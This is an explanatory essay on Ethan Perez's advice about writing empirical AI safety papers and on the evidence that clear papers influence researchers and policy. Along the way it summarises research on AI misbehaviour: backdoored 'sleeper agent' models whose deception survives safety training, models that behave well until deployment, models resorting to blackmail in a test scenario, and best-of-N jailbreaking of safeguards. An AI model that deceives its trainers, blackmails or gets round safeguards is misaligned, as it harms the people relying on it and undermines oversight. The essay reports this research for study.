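# Ethan Perez on clear papers in empirical AI safety research: the advice, the evidence and the objections

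## What Ethan Perez has said about papers and their influence

Ethan Perez is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and leads a team there that works on the safety of large language models. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advised him early on, says in its profile *Ethan Perez* that he completed a doctorate at New York University, with a thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models, and has worked at Anthropic since 2022. He does empirical alignment research, which uses experiments on real AI models to test whether they behave as intended and find ways to make them do so.

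Perez lists "initiating the model organisms of misalignment agenda" among his past work on his profile on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post. A model organism here is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study that flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. The agenda's best-known product is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper that Perez co-wrote, which reported that hidden bad behaviour trained into a model can survive standard safety training.

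Perez does much of this work with people new to research, so a fair number of beginners are likely to act on his research advice. He is one of eleven mentors in the Anthropic stream of MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. MATS's winter 2027 round offers twelve weeks of funded research, with a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. MATS's *Ethan Perez* lists his team's subjects as AI control (preventing catastrophe even if an AI system tries to get round its safeguards), adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that people craft to make a model misbehave) and other areas of safety. According to MATS's *Anthropic*, fellows in the stream try out projects for about a week before choosing, and many get funding and further mentoring afterwards to finish the work, "usually leading to a (co-)first author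 paper". Perez has also supervised researchers through the Astra Fellowship, a similar scheme.

### The claim

People often associate Perez with the view that clear, widely read papers are the main way empirical safety work changes minds and practice. *Sleeper Agents* is the usual example.

The word "main" makes this claim a comparison. Researchers and companies also change course because of private conversations, software that others adopt, briefings to officials, and product failures that were obvious without a paper. To rank papers above all of these, one would have to know their counterfactual impact, which is the difference each makes compared with what would have happened without it. If three groups were about to run the same experiment, the first paper to appear may get all the citations but have changed little.

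The word "clear" makes the claim stronger, because it credits the writing with part of an effect that might otherwise be due to the experiment. A paper may spread because its experiment is startling, even if the authors describe it badly. It may also spread because of its framing, meaning which question the authors present it as answering, which claims they put first and what they say those claims imply.

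### What the collaborator weights measure

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which Perez posted in February 2024, lists what his strong collaborators tend to do well, as a target for people who work with him. The list includes rough weights, which are the closest his published advice comes to numbers.

| What Perez looks for | Weight | What doing it well involves |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Testing a well-defined idea within about a day; running more experiments than a weekly meeting can cover |
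| Getting things to work | 25% | Working out why a method fails and fixing it; choosing good next steps without supervision |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Designing the right version of an experiment the first time |
| High-level direction | 10% | Judging independently which research questions matter |
| Communicating ideas clearly | 5% | Messages, plots and presentations that colleagues can take in quickly |
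| Other | 5% | Being a good teammate, easy to manage, quick to spot what the team could do better |

The first two rows together make up what Perez calls "getting ideas to work quickly", at 70%. Clear communication gets only 5%. This seems to contradict the claim, since a researcher who thought clear papers mattered most would probably give it more weight.

But the 5% is mostly about communication within a project, such as how long a supervisor needs to understand a result sent over Slack, the workplace chat program, and how many follow-up questions it takes. The weights also rate collaborators, not routes to influence. Communication could count for little in that rating while papers still brought a researcher most of their influence, so Perez neither makes the claim nor contradicts it by giving these weights. He also says that they apply to highly experimental work on language models and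 shift with a person's role. For someone on a first project, he counts execution more heavily because he, Perez, is often setting the direction.

The weights do show how much Perez values speed. He advises trying an idea in a chat window before training anything, and keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours so that they can run overnight. He also suggests cutting a test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300, to save time. A smaller test set gives a less precise measurement, and so a wider 95% confidence interval (a range around the measured value, built so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value). If a model misbehaves in half of its answers, 300 examples give a range of roughly 6 percentage points either side of the measurement, and 1,000 examples roughly 3. The wider range is often good enough for deciding what to run next, but it may not be good enough for a published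 comparison between two methods that differ by 4 points.

A reader asked under the post whether the tips still hold now that AI agents write the code. The reader argued that anyone with an agent can run a batch of experiments from an idea, so the hard part has become keeping the direction and understanding the results. This is a reasonable doubt about the weight on implementation speed, the largest in the table. If implementation speed stopped distinguishing one collaborator from another and the other weights kept their proportions, direction would rise from 20% to about 36%, and clear communication from 5% to about 9%. Even that may be too low for communication, since agents multiply the results a researcher can produce while the supervisor still has the same hour a week to look at them. But the MATS entry on the fellows the Anthropic stream wants lists little more than the ability to run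 many experiments quickly. Fellows may still have to meet that requirement, even if agents change how they do it.

### Where papers come into Perez's practice

A later part of *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* supports the claim better. There, Perez divides a project into exploring, executing and writing, and says that executing takes the vast majority of the time. Writing for outsiders usually means producing a preprint, which is a paper made public without waiting for peer review, usually on the arXiv server. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for this, with first-time authors at the longer end.

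His reason is that writing exposes gaps in the evidence. A team may have its main results but find, when it tries to state them, that it can't tell what is going on without another experiment, which it then has to run. If he is right, the weeks spent on a paper improve the research as well as its description, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a paper had an effect because of the research or the writing.

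Perez also has a set of paper-writing tips on his website, which he recommends to anyone writing for a machine learning audience and requires for every paper on which he is the main supervisor. Few other practices in the post are compulsory, and he describes most of his project norms as defaults that are open to discussion. The requirement is good evidence that he cares how papers read, but weaker evidence about what he thinks they achieve, because a supervisor could insist on clear writing simply to get work past reviewers or help students find jobs. In the same post, he also tells researchers that reading papers is generally less valuable than running their own experiments, which would be odd advice if he thought papers were the main way to change what researchers do.

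### Choosing what to demonstrate

In the 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez mostly defends starting with quick experiments and following whatever looks promising. Model organisms are one of his exceptions, because the uncertainty there is about which demonstration would be worth having, and more experiments don't resolve it. He suggests asking which results would be scientifically interesting, which would "move the needle on policy", and which demonstrations policymakers would want to see. For the policy question, he would consult people in close touch with policymakers.

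His example is *Sleeper Agents*. Evan Hubinger, a colleague on the project, spent about a week thinking through what kinds of model organism the team should demonstrate, and Perez says this is partly how they arrived at the one in the paper. That choice was as much about framing as experimental design, because it determined what question the paper could claim to answer. If *Sleeper Agents* did change minds, it was partly because of that week of thinking, which came before there was a paper to write clearly.

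Perez describes writing early in other projects too, drafting a two-page document that covers the problem, a possible solution and the experiments, and sending it to people whose judgement he respects. He says the most useful response at that stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely. However, one commenter under the interview judged that his method of selection would yield almost no counterfactual impact.

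### What evidence is supposed to do

The fullest account of how results might change minds is *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal that Perez wrote with colleagues at Anthropic. The most serious worries about AI concern systems that deceive the people training them, for instance by behaving well until deployment and then pursuing some other goal. The proposal starts from the fact that in 2023 there was almost no strong empirical evidence for or against such behaviour, and researchers were choosing what to work on largely on the basis of philosophical arguments.

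The scientific half of the proposal starts from the problem that a model that is very good at deceiving people will pass the tests meant to catch it. Researchers should therefore begin with models they have made deceptive themselves, and find out what produces the behaviour and which safety techniques remove it. They could then apply what they learn to models whose honesty is in doubt.

How much such a demonstration ought to persuade anyone depends on how much help the model needed. Perez and his co-authors set out four degrees of realism:

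- the model can misbehave when researchers train or instruct it to;
- the misbehaviour appears in a training setup that makes it especially likely;
- it appears under ordinary training;
- it appears even though the developers trained against it.

The first kind of result proves only that the behaviour is possible, while the last would be evidence that careful developers should expect it. Even a very readable paper can lead a reader to mistake the first kind for the last.

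The other half of the proposal concerns coordination. If alignment turns out to be a serious problem, somebody will have to ask companies and governments to make sacrifices, such as pausing the development of larger models or using safer training methods that produce less capable systems. Those sacrifices will grow as the systems become more valuable. Perez and his co-authors want evidence strong enough to convince almost every serious machine learning researcher of the risk, if it is real, and they want the papers demonstrating it to have "Nature-level significance", after the scientific journal. Once researchers agreed, governments could act more easily and companies would have a weaker case for pressing ahead.

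The proposal's precedent is the ozone layer. Scientific agreement that industrial chemicals were damaging it made possible the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted them. (The proposal names the chemicals as hydrofluorocarbons, but they were chlorofluorocarbons, which hydrofluorocarbons later replaced.) The comparison is a useful example of consensus coming before regulation. It is less useful for judging the influence of papers, because the treaty rested on a consensus rather than on any single publication, and the proposal does not discuss how much good writing contributes to a consensus.

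Perez and his co-authors also say that if model organisms proved very hard to make, that would suggest alignment is easier than they had expected, and there would be less need for coordination. The proposal is therefore not a plan to persuade people of a fixed conclusion. But a paper reporting that researchers could not make a model deceive them would probably get fewer readers than one reporting that they could, and the failure may only mean that the researchers lacked skill or that the model was too weak.

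This proposal comes closer to the claim than anything else Perez has put his name to. It gives published evidence a large role in changing what researchers believe and, through them, what companies and governments do. It does not say that papers matter more than other routes, or that clarity is what makes them influential.

Perez is not known to have gone further in any post, talk or interview from 2025 or 2026. The claim is an interpretation of his practice, and he has not stated it himself. His profile lists nine posts from 2025. Six present research, two give practical advice (on research slides and on workflows and code), and one is an appeal to people who hold shares in AI companies to donate sooner.

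One of the six, *Agentic Misalignment*, became known for models resorting to blackmail in a test scenario. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk before (quoted in Willison, 2026). The speaker valued a result that one person can retell to another who will never open the paper. The speaker is unnamed, and nothing identifies them as Perez, but the remark fits his question in the interview about which demonstrations would interest policymakers.

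## How to turn results into a paper that readers understand

Most projects end with charts, several failed runs and a handful of findings that don't obviously belong together, so the authors have to decide what the paper is about. In *How to write a technical paper or a research paper*, Michael Ernst, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, suggests a way to decide. He thinks the goal of a paper is to change people's behaviour, such as how they think about a problem or which method they use, so authors should work out which change they want and build the paper around it.

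### Settling on the claims

Teams often leave this decision until they have finished the experiments. In *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, a guide from January 2025, Chua and Hughes suggest starting much earlier, by using slides at the weekly meeting to set out the story the paper would currently tell, getting feedback on it, and changing it as results come in. A supervisor who thinks the team is asking the wrong question can then say so while there is still time to run different experiments. If a team skips this, the co-authors tend to discover only at the first draft that they had different papers in mind.

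Perez's LessWrong profile lists the guide among his posts, but James Chua and John Hughes wrote it. Both had taken part in MATS. Hughes was working under Perez at the time, and Chua under Owain Evans, another safety researcher. The guide is therefore reasonable evidence of what people who report to Perez have found useful, but it doesn't state his own views.

A paper's story can change during a project. Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. The team trains a model on 2,000 conversations in which the assistant politely corrects a mistaken user. It then tests the model on questions where the user states a false belief, and finds that the share of answers endorsing the belief has fallen from 51.4% to 41.6%. (The percentages come from an example chart in the guide by Chua and Hughes.) In the third week,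 the team's story is that training on corrections makes models honest. A colleague points out that the test covers only one kind of dishonesty, so the team narrows its story to a claim it can defend, which is that the training makes this model less likely to endorse a user's false belief.

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) recommends limiting such a story to one to three specific new claims that fit a single theme, with everything else in the paper supporting them. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside language models and has supervised more than twenty papers, argues that readers seldom take away more than a few sentences, so authors who don't choose those sentences may find that readers remember something minor. He suggests describing the work aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back. If they repeat a different claim from the one intended,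 the framing isn't ready.

This advice fits well with revising the story every week. The risk of an early story is that after telling it for a month, a team won't welcome a result that spoils it. Nanda warns authors about the temptation to ignore such results. He also tells them to keep track of which results came before the claim and which came after, because a prediction confirmed by a planned experiment is more impressive than an explanation fitted to existing results. Chua and Hughes recommend keeping the weekly slides in a single deck for the whole project, and a team that dates its slides has a record of what it believed before each experiment.

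The wording of a claim also has to match the kind of evidence for it. Nanda distinguishes claims that something happens at least once from claims that it happens across a wide range of cases. One trustworthy example, such as a model organism that researchers trained to misbehave, is enough to show that something can happen. A claim that models generally behave this way needs evidence from many models and settings.

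### Finding the missing experiments

The weeks Perez allows for a paper include time for experiments that the authors realize are missing as they write. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he says that some of these experiments only help the authors make a point clearly.

The team working on sycophancy would find a more serious gap when it tried to write "the model has learned to correct false beliefs". Every user in its test was wrong, so a model that had only learned to contradict people could produce the same fall from 51.4% to 41.6%. To tell the two apart, the team needs another test in which users state true beliefs. If the model also disputes those more often after training, it has learned to contradict people, and the paper needs a different claim.

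Other gaps are easier to predict. A one-line instruction not to defer to the user might work as well as the training. That instruction is a baseline, a simpler alternative that the new method has to beat, and Nanda warns that authors naturally put more effort into their own method than into the baseline. It might also be that any 2,000 extra conversations would have had the same effect, which the team could check by training another copy of the model on ordinary ones. Chua and Hughes suggest listing the simple explanations that would invalidate a result, and having an answer ready when the supervisor asks whether more data would help. Nanda also wants authors to verify at least three-quarters of the experiments they mention in the paper, and to re-implement the critical ones in a different way if they can.

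Writing turns up these gaps, so it makes sense to start while there is time to fill them. Nanda begins with a few bullet points that give the claims and the evidence. An author who can only finish a bullet point with a phrase like "sheds light on" has probably found a gap. Nanda then outlines the introduction, outlines the whole paper, and drafts the figures before writing any prose. He asks for comments at every stage, because a supervisor can criticise an outline much faster than eight dense pages.

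Chua had a similar experience with slides. Chua and Hughes say that his first decks took one or two days each, and that while making them he saw where he needed more samples or lacked a control. A deck now takes him half a day. Ernst likewise says that writing forces authors to understand their ideas more deeply. This is testimony, since none of them compared projects that started writing early with projects that didn't. But they work in different areas of computer science and describe much the same thing.

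If they are right, authors lose something when they let an AI model write the first draft. The *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* of a Columbia University laboratory requires members to write all first drafts of papers without AI. The lab also expects them to know their experiments well enough to answer a reasonable first follow-up question without checking with an AI assistant. Nanda is less strict, and suggests that an author with writer's block give a language model the outline and ask for a draft, though not copy the result into the paper. By then the author has chosen the claims and matched them to evidence, and so has done much of the useful thinking. The Columbia rule is better for an author who is still unsure what the results mean.

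### The title, the abstract and Figure 1

Perez's advice on reading papers suggests how a published paper will be read. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he recommends keeping up through Twitter, Slack and whatever colleagues send. If a paper is only loosely related to his work, he reads the title, abstract and Figure 1, and usually stops there. He also reads the introduction if the paper is so poorly written that he still can't tell what the authors did. He recommends reading all of a paper, and perhaps parts of the appendix, when it bears directly on one's own project, but he says such papers are rare.

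Most people who open a paper may see only a few hundred words and one picture. Nanda tells authors to spend about the same amount of time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, and says he is only half joking. He multiplies the number of people who read each part by the time they spend on it. If 1,000 people read the abstract for a minute, 200 read the introduction for five minutes and 30 read the rest for half an hour, the totals are 1,000, 1,000 and 900 minutes. If most readers behave like Perez, authors should spend less time on the introduction than Nanda suggests, and more on the title and Figure 1. The 30 people who read everything still matter disproportionately, because they are the ones likely to build on the work or find a mistake in it.

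For the abstract, Nanda suggests opening with an uncontroversial sentence that tells readers which part of the field they are in, then one that says what is missing. The contribution comes next, then the main evidence, if possible with a number, and finally what the result implies and how strong the evidence is. If the test with correct users came out well, the sycophancy paper might have this abstract:

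> Language models often agree with users who are wrong. Nobody knows whether brief training can reduce this without making models argumentative. We trained a model on 2,000 conversations in which an assistant corrects a mistaken user. The trained model endorsed false beliefs in 41.6% of its answers, down from 51.4%, and disputed true beliefs no more often than before. This shows the method can work, but we tested only one model on short factual questions, so we do not know how widely it works.

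The last sentence makes the result sound smaller and will probably lose the paper some readers. Nanda accepts this, saying that scientific integrity may bring less hype but earns respect from "the researchers who matter". That is easier for an established researcher to say than for a first-time author, who loses the attention straight away and has to wait for the respect. Another reason to keep the sentence is that, if most readers stop after the abstract, they will never see a limitation that appears only in the discussion section.

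Titles get less advice, but one commenter under the slides guide calls noun titles such as "Summary" low value and recommends sentences or verbs, which works for papers too. Someone who reads only the title "Training on corrections makes a model less sycophantic" still learns the finding, which they wouldn't from "On sycophancy in language models". For Figure 1, Nanda likes an explanatory diagram that would catch the eye as the first image in a Twitter thread about the paper. The sycophancy team could show one test question with the model's answers before and after training, beside a chart of the two sycophancy rates. If a colleague from another project can't say what the paper found after looking at the figure and its caption, the figure needs more work.

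### Charts and error bars

Most of Chua and Hughes's advice on charts is meant to save a busy supervisor effort. They prefer bar charts to anything complicated, with at most three to five colours. They label the axes, say whether a higher or lower number is better, and print the value on each bar so that nobody has to read it off the axis. They also show the prompt, the text the researchers gave the model, so that people can criticise the experiment as well as the conclusion. *Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, an online list of advice for machine learning authors, adds that a figure should have a single message and that authors should split any figure that makes several points.

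The commenter who dislikes noun titles also argued that nobody should spend an hour of their own time to save the audience five minutes. That makes sense for a meeting with one supervisor, but if a paper has 500 readers, an hour that saves each of them five minutes saves more than 40 hours in total.

Printed values don't show how much of a difference might be luck. For a proportion such as a sycophancy rate, Chua and Hughes use the standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically vary if the researchers drew a new sample of the same size:

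SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the measured proportion and N is the number of answers. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × SE on either side of the measured value. Suppose the team collected 300 answers from each version of the model. For the untrained model, SE is √(0.514 × 0.486/300), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the interval is 51.4% ± 5.7 points. For the trained model, the interval is 41.6% ± 5.6 points.

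These two intervals overlap, running from 45.7% to 57.1% and from 36.0% to 47.2%. Overlap is the wrong test of whether the difference might be zero, though many readers would use it. Luck is unlikely to have pushed one measurement far up and the other far down at the same time, so the two errors partly offset each other. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 4.1 points. That gives a difference of 9.8 ± 7.9 points, which excludes zero. The commenter under the slides guide recommends putting the error bar on the difference for comparisons like this.

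| Answers per version | Before training | After training | Difference | Range excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.4% ± 9.8 | 41.6% ± 9.7 | 9.8 ± 13.8 | No |
| 300 | 51.4% ± 5.7 | 41.6% ± 5.6 | 9.8 ± 7.9 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 51.4% ± 3.1 | 41.6% ± 3.1 | 9.8 ± 4.4 | Yes |

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez treats 300 examples as the minimum size for a test set and calls 1,000 "pretty safe". He bases the minimum on plotting trends for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. With 300 answers per version, the sycophancy result is only just statistically significant. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). Nanda distrusts results in that range. He cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p at or below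 0.005 held up, but only 28% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05 did. Language model experiments may have a better record than psychology, but they are often cheap to extend. If the rates stayed the same, a little over 400 answers per version would bring p below 0.005.

The calculation assumes that the two samples are independent, as they would be if each version of the model answered its own random set of questions. But researchers usually give both versions the same questions, and they should then compare the answers question by question, which often gives a narrower range. If the two versions gave different verdicts on only 20% of 300 shared questions, the difference would be 9.8 ± 4.9.

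Chua and Hughes call their formula a heuristic because it leaves out other sources of variation, including random seeds and prompt wording. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples. If the team trained the model again with another seed, the rate might be 46% instead of 41.6%, and they would never discover this by asking the first model more questions. To measure this variation, they would have to train the model with several seeds and test each copy with several prompt wordings. An error bar that covers only the choice of questions can make a result look much more reliable than it is, so the caption should say what the bar includes.

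### Choosing axes that show a trend

Many results about language models are trends rather than comparisons between two bars. Perez thinks that many plots of these trends, perhaps most, should have a logarithmic scale on one or both axes, so that equal distances represent equal multiples. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and researchers can extend that line to make predictions.

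His example in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* is a paper he worked on about best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that tries many variations of a forbidden request until one gets past a model's safeguards. He and his colleagues found a power law only when they plotted the negative logarithm of the attack's success rate instead of the rate itself, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

| Attempts | Success rate | −log(success rate) |
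|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 22% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 47% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 0.19 |

The success rate rises by 17 points, then 25, 22 and 14, with no obvious pattern. The numbers in the last column halve with every tenfold increase in attempts. If that continued, the success rate would be about 91% at 100,000 attempts.

But few people outside the field can read a negative logarithm at a glance. Chua and Hughes also recommend looking for such trends, but they keep these plots in the backup slides and use simple charts in the main presentation. A paper can do the same by plotting plain success rates in Figure 1 and putting the straight-line plot later, where specialists will look for it.

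### Writing the sentences

Perez's compulsory writing tips are on a page called *Easy Paper Writing Tips*. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he says the page is mostly about style and clarity, with links at the bottom to more substantial advice on computer science papers. As examples of the style, he points to his recent first-author papers, especially one on using language models to find inputs that make other language models misbehave.

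*Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, by the GitHub user max-andr (2026), combines public advice from Perez, Nanda, Jacob Steinhardt and Jakob Foerster into instructions for Claude to follow when it writes or polishes a paper. The guide does not record which researcher each rule came from. Its rules for sentences include putting the verb early, naming who did what, keeping to one idea per sentence, following "this" with a noun, and using the same term for the same thing. It also suggests trying to delete about a third of the words in a first draft.

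A first draft of the sycophancy paper might contain this sentence: "It was observed that, following the application of our correction-based approach, there was a very significant improvement in performance with respect to sycophancy, and this could potentially be useful." A reader can't tell what the team did, what improved, by how much, or whether "significant" refers to a statistical test. A version that follows the rules is twelve words shorter and gives the method, the measure and the size of the change: "Training on 2,000 corrections cut the share of answers endorsing a false belief from 51.4% to 41.6%."

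Some of the rules in the file are too strict. max-andr tells authors never to use the passive voice. *Writing clear and concise sentences*, a University of Edinburgh guide, also prefers active sentences but accepts that passive ones are sometimes clear and appropriate. The file also reverses one of Nanda's points by describing results that came before the claim as more impressive than later interpretations. An author should correct that line before giving the file to Claude.

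The rule most likely to do harm in a safety paper is to almost always drop hedging words such as "may" and "can". If a team cuts "may" from "the model may have learned to contradict users", it presents a possibility as a finding. It is better to keep the doubt and explain it, as in "We tested only users who were wrong, so the model may have learned to contradict everyone."

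## Whether clear, widely read papers change minds and practice

The claim that people associate with Perez combines four smaller ones, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- clear writing makes readers think better of a paper;
- people read and cite a paper more if they think well of it;
- a widely read paper changes what its readers believe;
- those changed beliefs alter what laboratories and governments do.

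Researchers have run controlled experiments on how papers are written and promoted, mostly outside AI. There is less evidence on whether papers change beliefs and decisions about AI risk, and it consists mostly of what happened after particular papers came out.

### What better writing does to readers' judgement

The most useful experiment comes from economics. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 papers from 22 PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors together spent about six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, without changing the technical content. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, but never both versions of the same paper.

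Editing raised the economists' rating of a paper's overall quality by 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It also raised their stated chance of accepting the paper for a conference by 8.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 14), from about 59%.

A separate panel of 18 writing specialists rated the writing in the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations higher than in the originals. The economists' scores for the writing rose by only 0.2 standard deviations, which could be chance. They seem to have mistaken some of the improvement in the writing for better research.

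The reading conditions in this experiment were similar to those a safety paper faces. The typical economist spent four and a half minutes on a paper, and Perez gives most papers a similarly quick look. The papers were less like safety papers. Students wrote them, and only four of the 22 students were native English speakers, whereas a paper from Anthropic usually has many experienced co-authors. Editing raised the chance of acceptance by 11 points for the half of the papers that were worst written to begin with. For the better half, the gain was under 6 points and could be chance. Feld and colleagues conclude that editing helps poor writers most. That is plausible, but the difference between the two halves could easily be chance too (p = 0.35), so the experiment doesn't show whether a competent team would benefit from more polishing.

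An earlier study found the opposite. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong varied how well the conclusions of four management papers were written, and experts rated the better-written versions lower. Four papers are not much evidence, but the result is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

The evidence for machine learning is only correlational. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, analysed 150,634 reviews from ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, and compared reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, reviewers who scored the presentation one point higher gave an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, even when their soundness and contribution scores matched. The difference in overall rating was about two and a half times as large for a one-point difference in contribution. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025)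 also found that the overall rating tracks contribution most closely, followed by soundness. Bichler and Gopal point out that a reviewer who likes a paper may raise every score, so the presentation score may not affect the overall rating.

Reviewers don't always reward plain writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of preprints by the length of their sentences and words. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. Both patterns also appeared in the review scores of 7,243 ICLR submissions. Complex prose may be more common in technical work, so the results don't show that anyone gains by writing obscurely. The reversal suggests that complex prose is becoming a weaker sign of care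 now that anyone can generate it.

Reviewers may also favor confident writing. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six AI models reviewed paired rewrites of the same papers. All six gave the more confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three rated those versions clearer. An author could therefore get higher marks from an AI reviewer by sounding more confident, without explaining anything better. Human reviewers may not react the same way.

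### From a good opinion to readers and citations

Papers with higher review scores tend to collect more citations, as we would expect if people read and cite what they think is good, but the relationship is weak. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared scores with citation rates for 15,002 accepted papers and found a correlation of 0.19, so the scores account for less than 4% of the variation in citation rates. At NeurIPS, another leading conference, the correlation was about 0.1. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reported no significant relationship between the scores of NeurIPS 2014 papers and their citations seven years after the conference.

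These figures probably understate the connection, because they leave out the rejected papers, which had the lowest scores. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) covered every submission to ICLR 2020. Papers with higher scores got more citations, but mostly because the conference accepted them, which gave them an audience. Among the papers that were given a talk, scores and citations were unrelated.

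Good writing might have only a small effect on citations. As a rough calculation, if editing raises a paper's score by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the economics experiment, and the correlation of 0.19 is entirely causal, editing would raise citations by about 0.04 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. No author would notice a change that small. Better writing matters more when it gets a borderline paper accepted. A preprint from a famous laboratory gains less from acceptance, since it will find readers without a conference.

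Such a preprint usually reaches readers through social media, where researchers have run randomised trials of promotion. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial by eleven life scientists, most of them with large followings on Twitter (now X). Each month they picked five new papers from a journal at random, and one scientist tweeted about one of the five. On the day of the tweet, people downloaded that paper 3.9 times as often as the others. After three years the tweeted papers had slightly more citations on average, but the difference could be due to chance. *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) followed 177 neurosurgery articles for four and a half years. The promoted articles ended up with fewer citations, though that difference was not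 statistically significant either. In a third trial, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, promotion raised online attention scores but not the number of people who saved or cited an article.

The study of AI papers gave a very different result. In *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked at papers shared by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two X accounts that many AI researchers follow. They paired each paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic, whose authors had similar standing.

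| Study | Method | Papers, promoted v. not | Citations, promoted v. not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and colleagues | Random assignment | 110 v. 440 | Mean 13.4 v. 12.0 after 3 years |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Random assignment | 89 v. 88 | Mean 12.8 v. 16.5 after 4.5 years |
| *The impact of Twitter/X promotion* | Random assignment | 80 v. 82 | Median 1 v. 1 after about a year |
| Weissburg and colleagues, AK | Matched pairs | 6,890 pairs | Median 24 v. 14 |
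| Weissburg and colleagues, Komatsuzaki | Matched pairs | 955 pairs | Median 31 v. 12 |

The two accounts post half of the papers they share within a day of release, so they can't be picking papers that already have many citations. But they may well be picking papers that look exciting, which other researchers would have cited anyway. Weissburg and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that shared and unshared papers had similar review scores. They also adjusted their estimates for those scores, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Both checks are weak, because review scores predict later citations so poorly.

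However, the randomised trials may understate the effect of promotion in AI. They could have missed a real effect, since Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers, three times as many as they had, to detect an increase of the size they saw. Their tweets also brought each paper only 18 clicks on average. AI researchers rely on X much more heavily. Sharing probably does increase citations of AI papers, but by less than the matched pairs suggest.

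Perez asks what would interest policymakers, but citations are also a poor measure of a paper's influence on them. An official who reads a paper and changes a plan will almost never cite it. Some of the extra downloads in the life sciences trial may have come from such officials, but nobody followed up with the people who downloaded the papers.

### What happened after *Sleeper Agents*

*Sleeper Agents*, which found that hidden bad behaviour can survive standard safety training, was widely read. Technology news sites, including TechCrunch and Ars Technica, covered it within days, and hundreds of papers have cited it. The popular newsletter Astral Codex Ten discussed it in *AI Sleeper Agents*. Evan Hubinger, its first author, talked about it at length in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training* and again in December 2024 with Filan (2024),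 in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

It is harder to say whose beliefs the paper changed. In their 2023 proposal, Perez and his co-authors wrote that if standard training removed the deception from every model they had designed to deceive, that would be evidence that such behaviour was unlikely in practice. They added that they already had some preliminary evidence to the contrary. The people closest to the work had therefore learned the main lesson from the experiments months before the paper came out.

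Anyone who had assumed that ordinary safety training would fix a deceptive model now had reason to be less sure. But the result proved only that deception could survive such training. At least some of the popular coverage made this clear, and Astral Codex Ten described the models as toys that the researchers had made deliberately. Nearly a year later, Filan was still asking Hubinger whether the models were a good stand-in for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its trainers' aims. No known survey measured researchers' or officials' views of these risks before and after the paper, so the evidence of its effect on opinion is anecdotal.

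Later research is better evidence of influence, although much of it came from the same company. Anthropic went on to study how to catch such models, as the popular explainer *AI Sleeper Agents: How Anthropic Trains and Catches Them* describes. Hubinger's team also produced *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study of whether a model that learns small kinds of cheating goes on to worse ones. Researchers who had already committed to model organisms in 2023 would probably have done something similar however many people read *Sleeper Agents*. Work by groups with no such plans would be better evidence that the paper made a difference, but even those groups may cite it only because they need a reference for a familiar idea.

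The same caution applies to official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, summarises the evidence on AI risks for governments and has 93 named authors. Two of them, David Duvenaud and Sören Mindermann, also co-wrote *Sleeper Agents*. If a report like this cites the paper, that shows only that experts on the subject know it, which is expected when two of them helped write it, and not that a minister or regulator did anything differently. The overlap also suggests another way research can reach governments, which is that researchers can explain their experiments to officials themselves.

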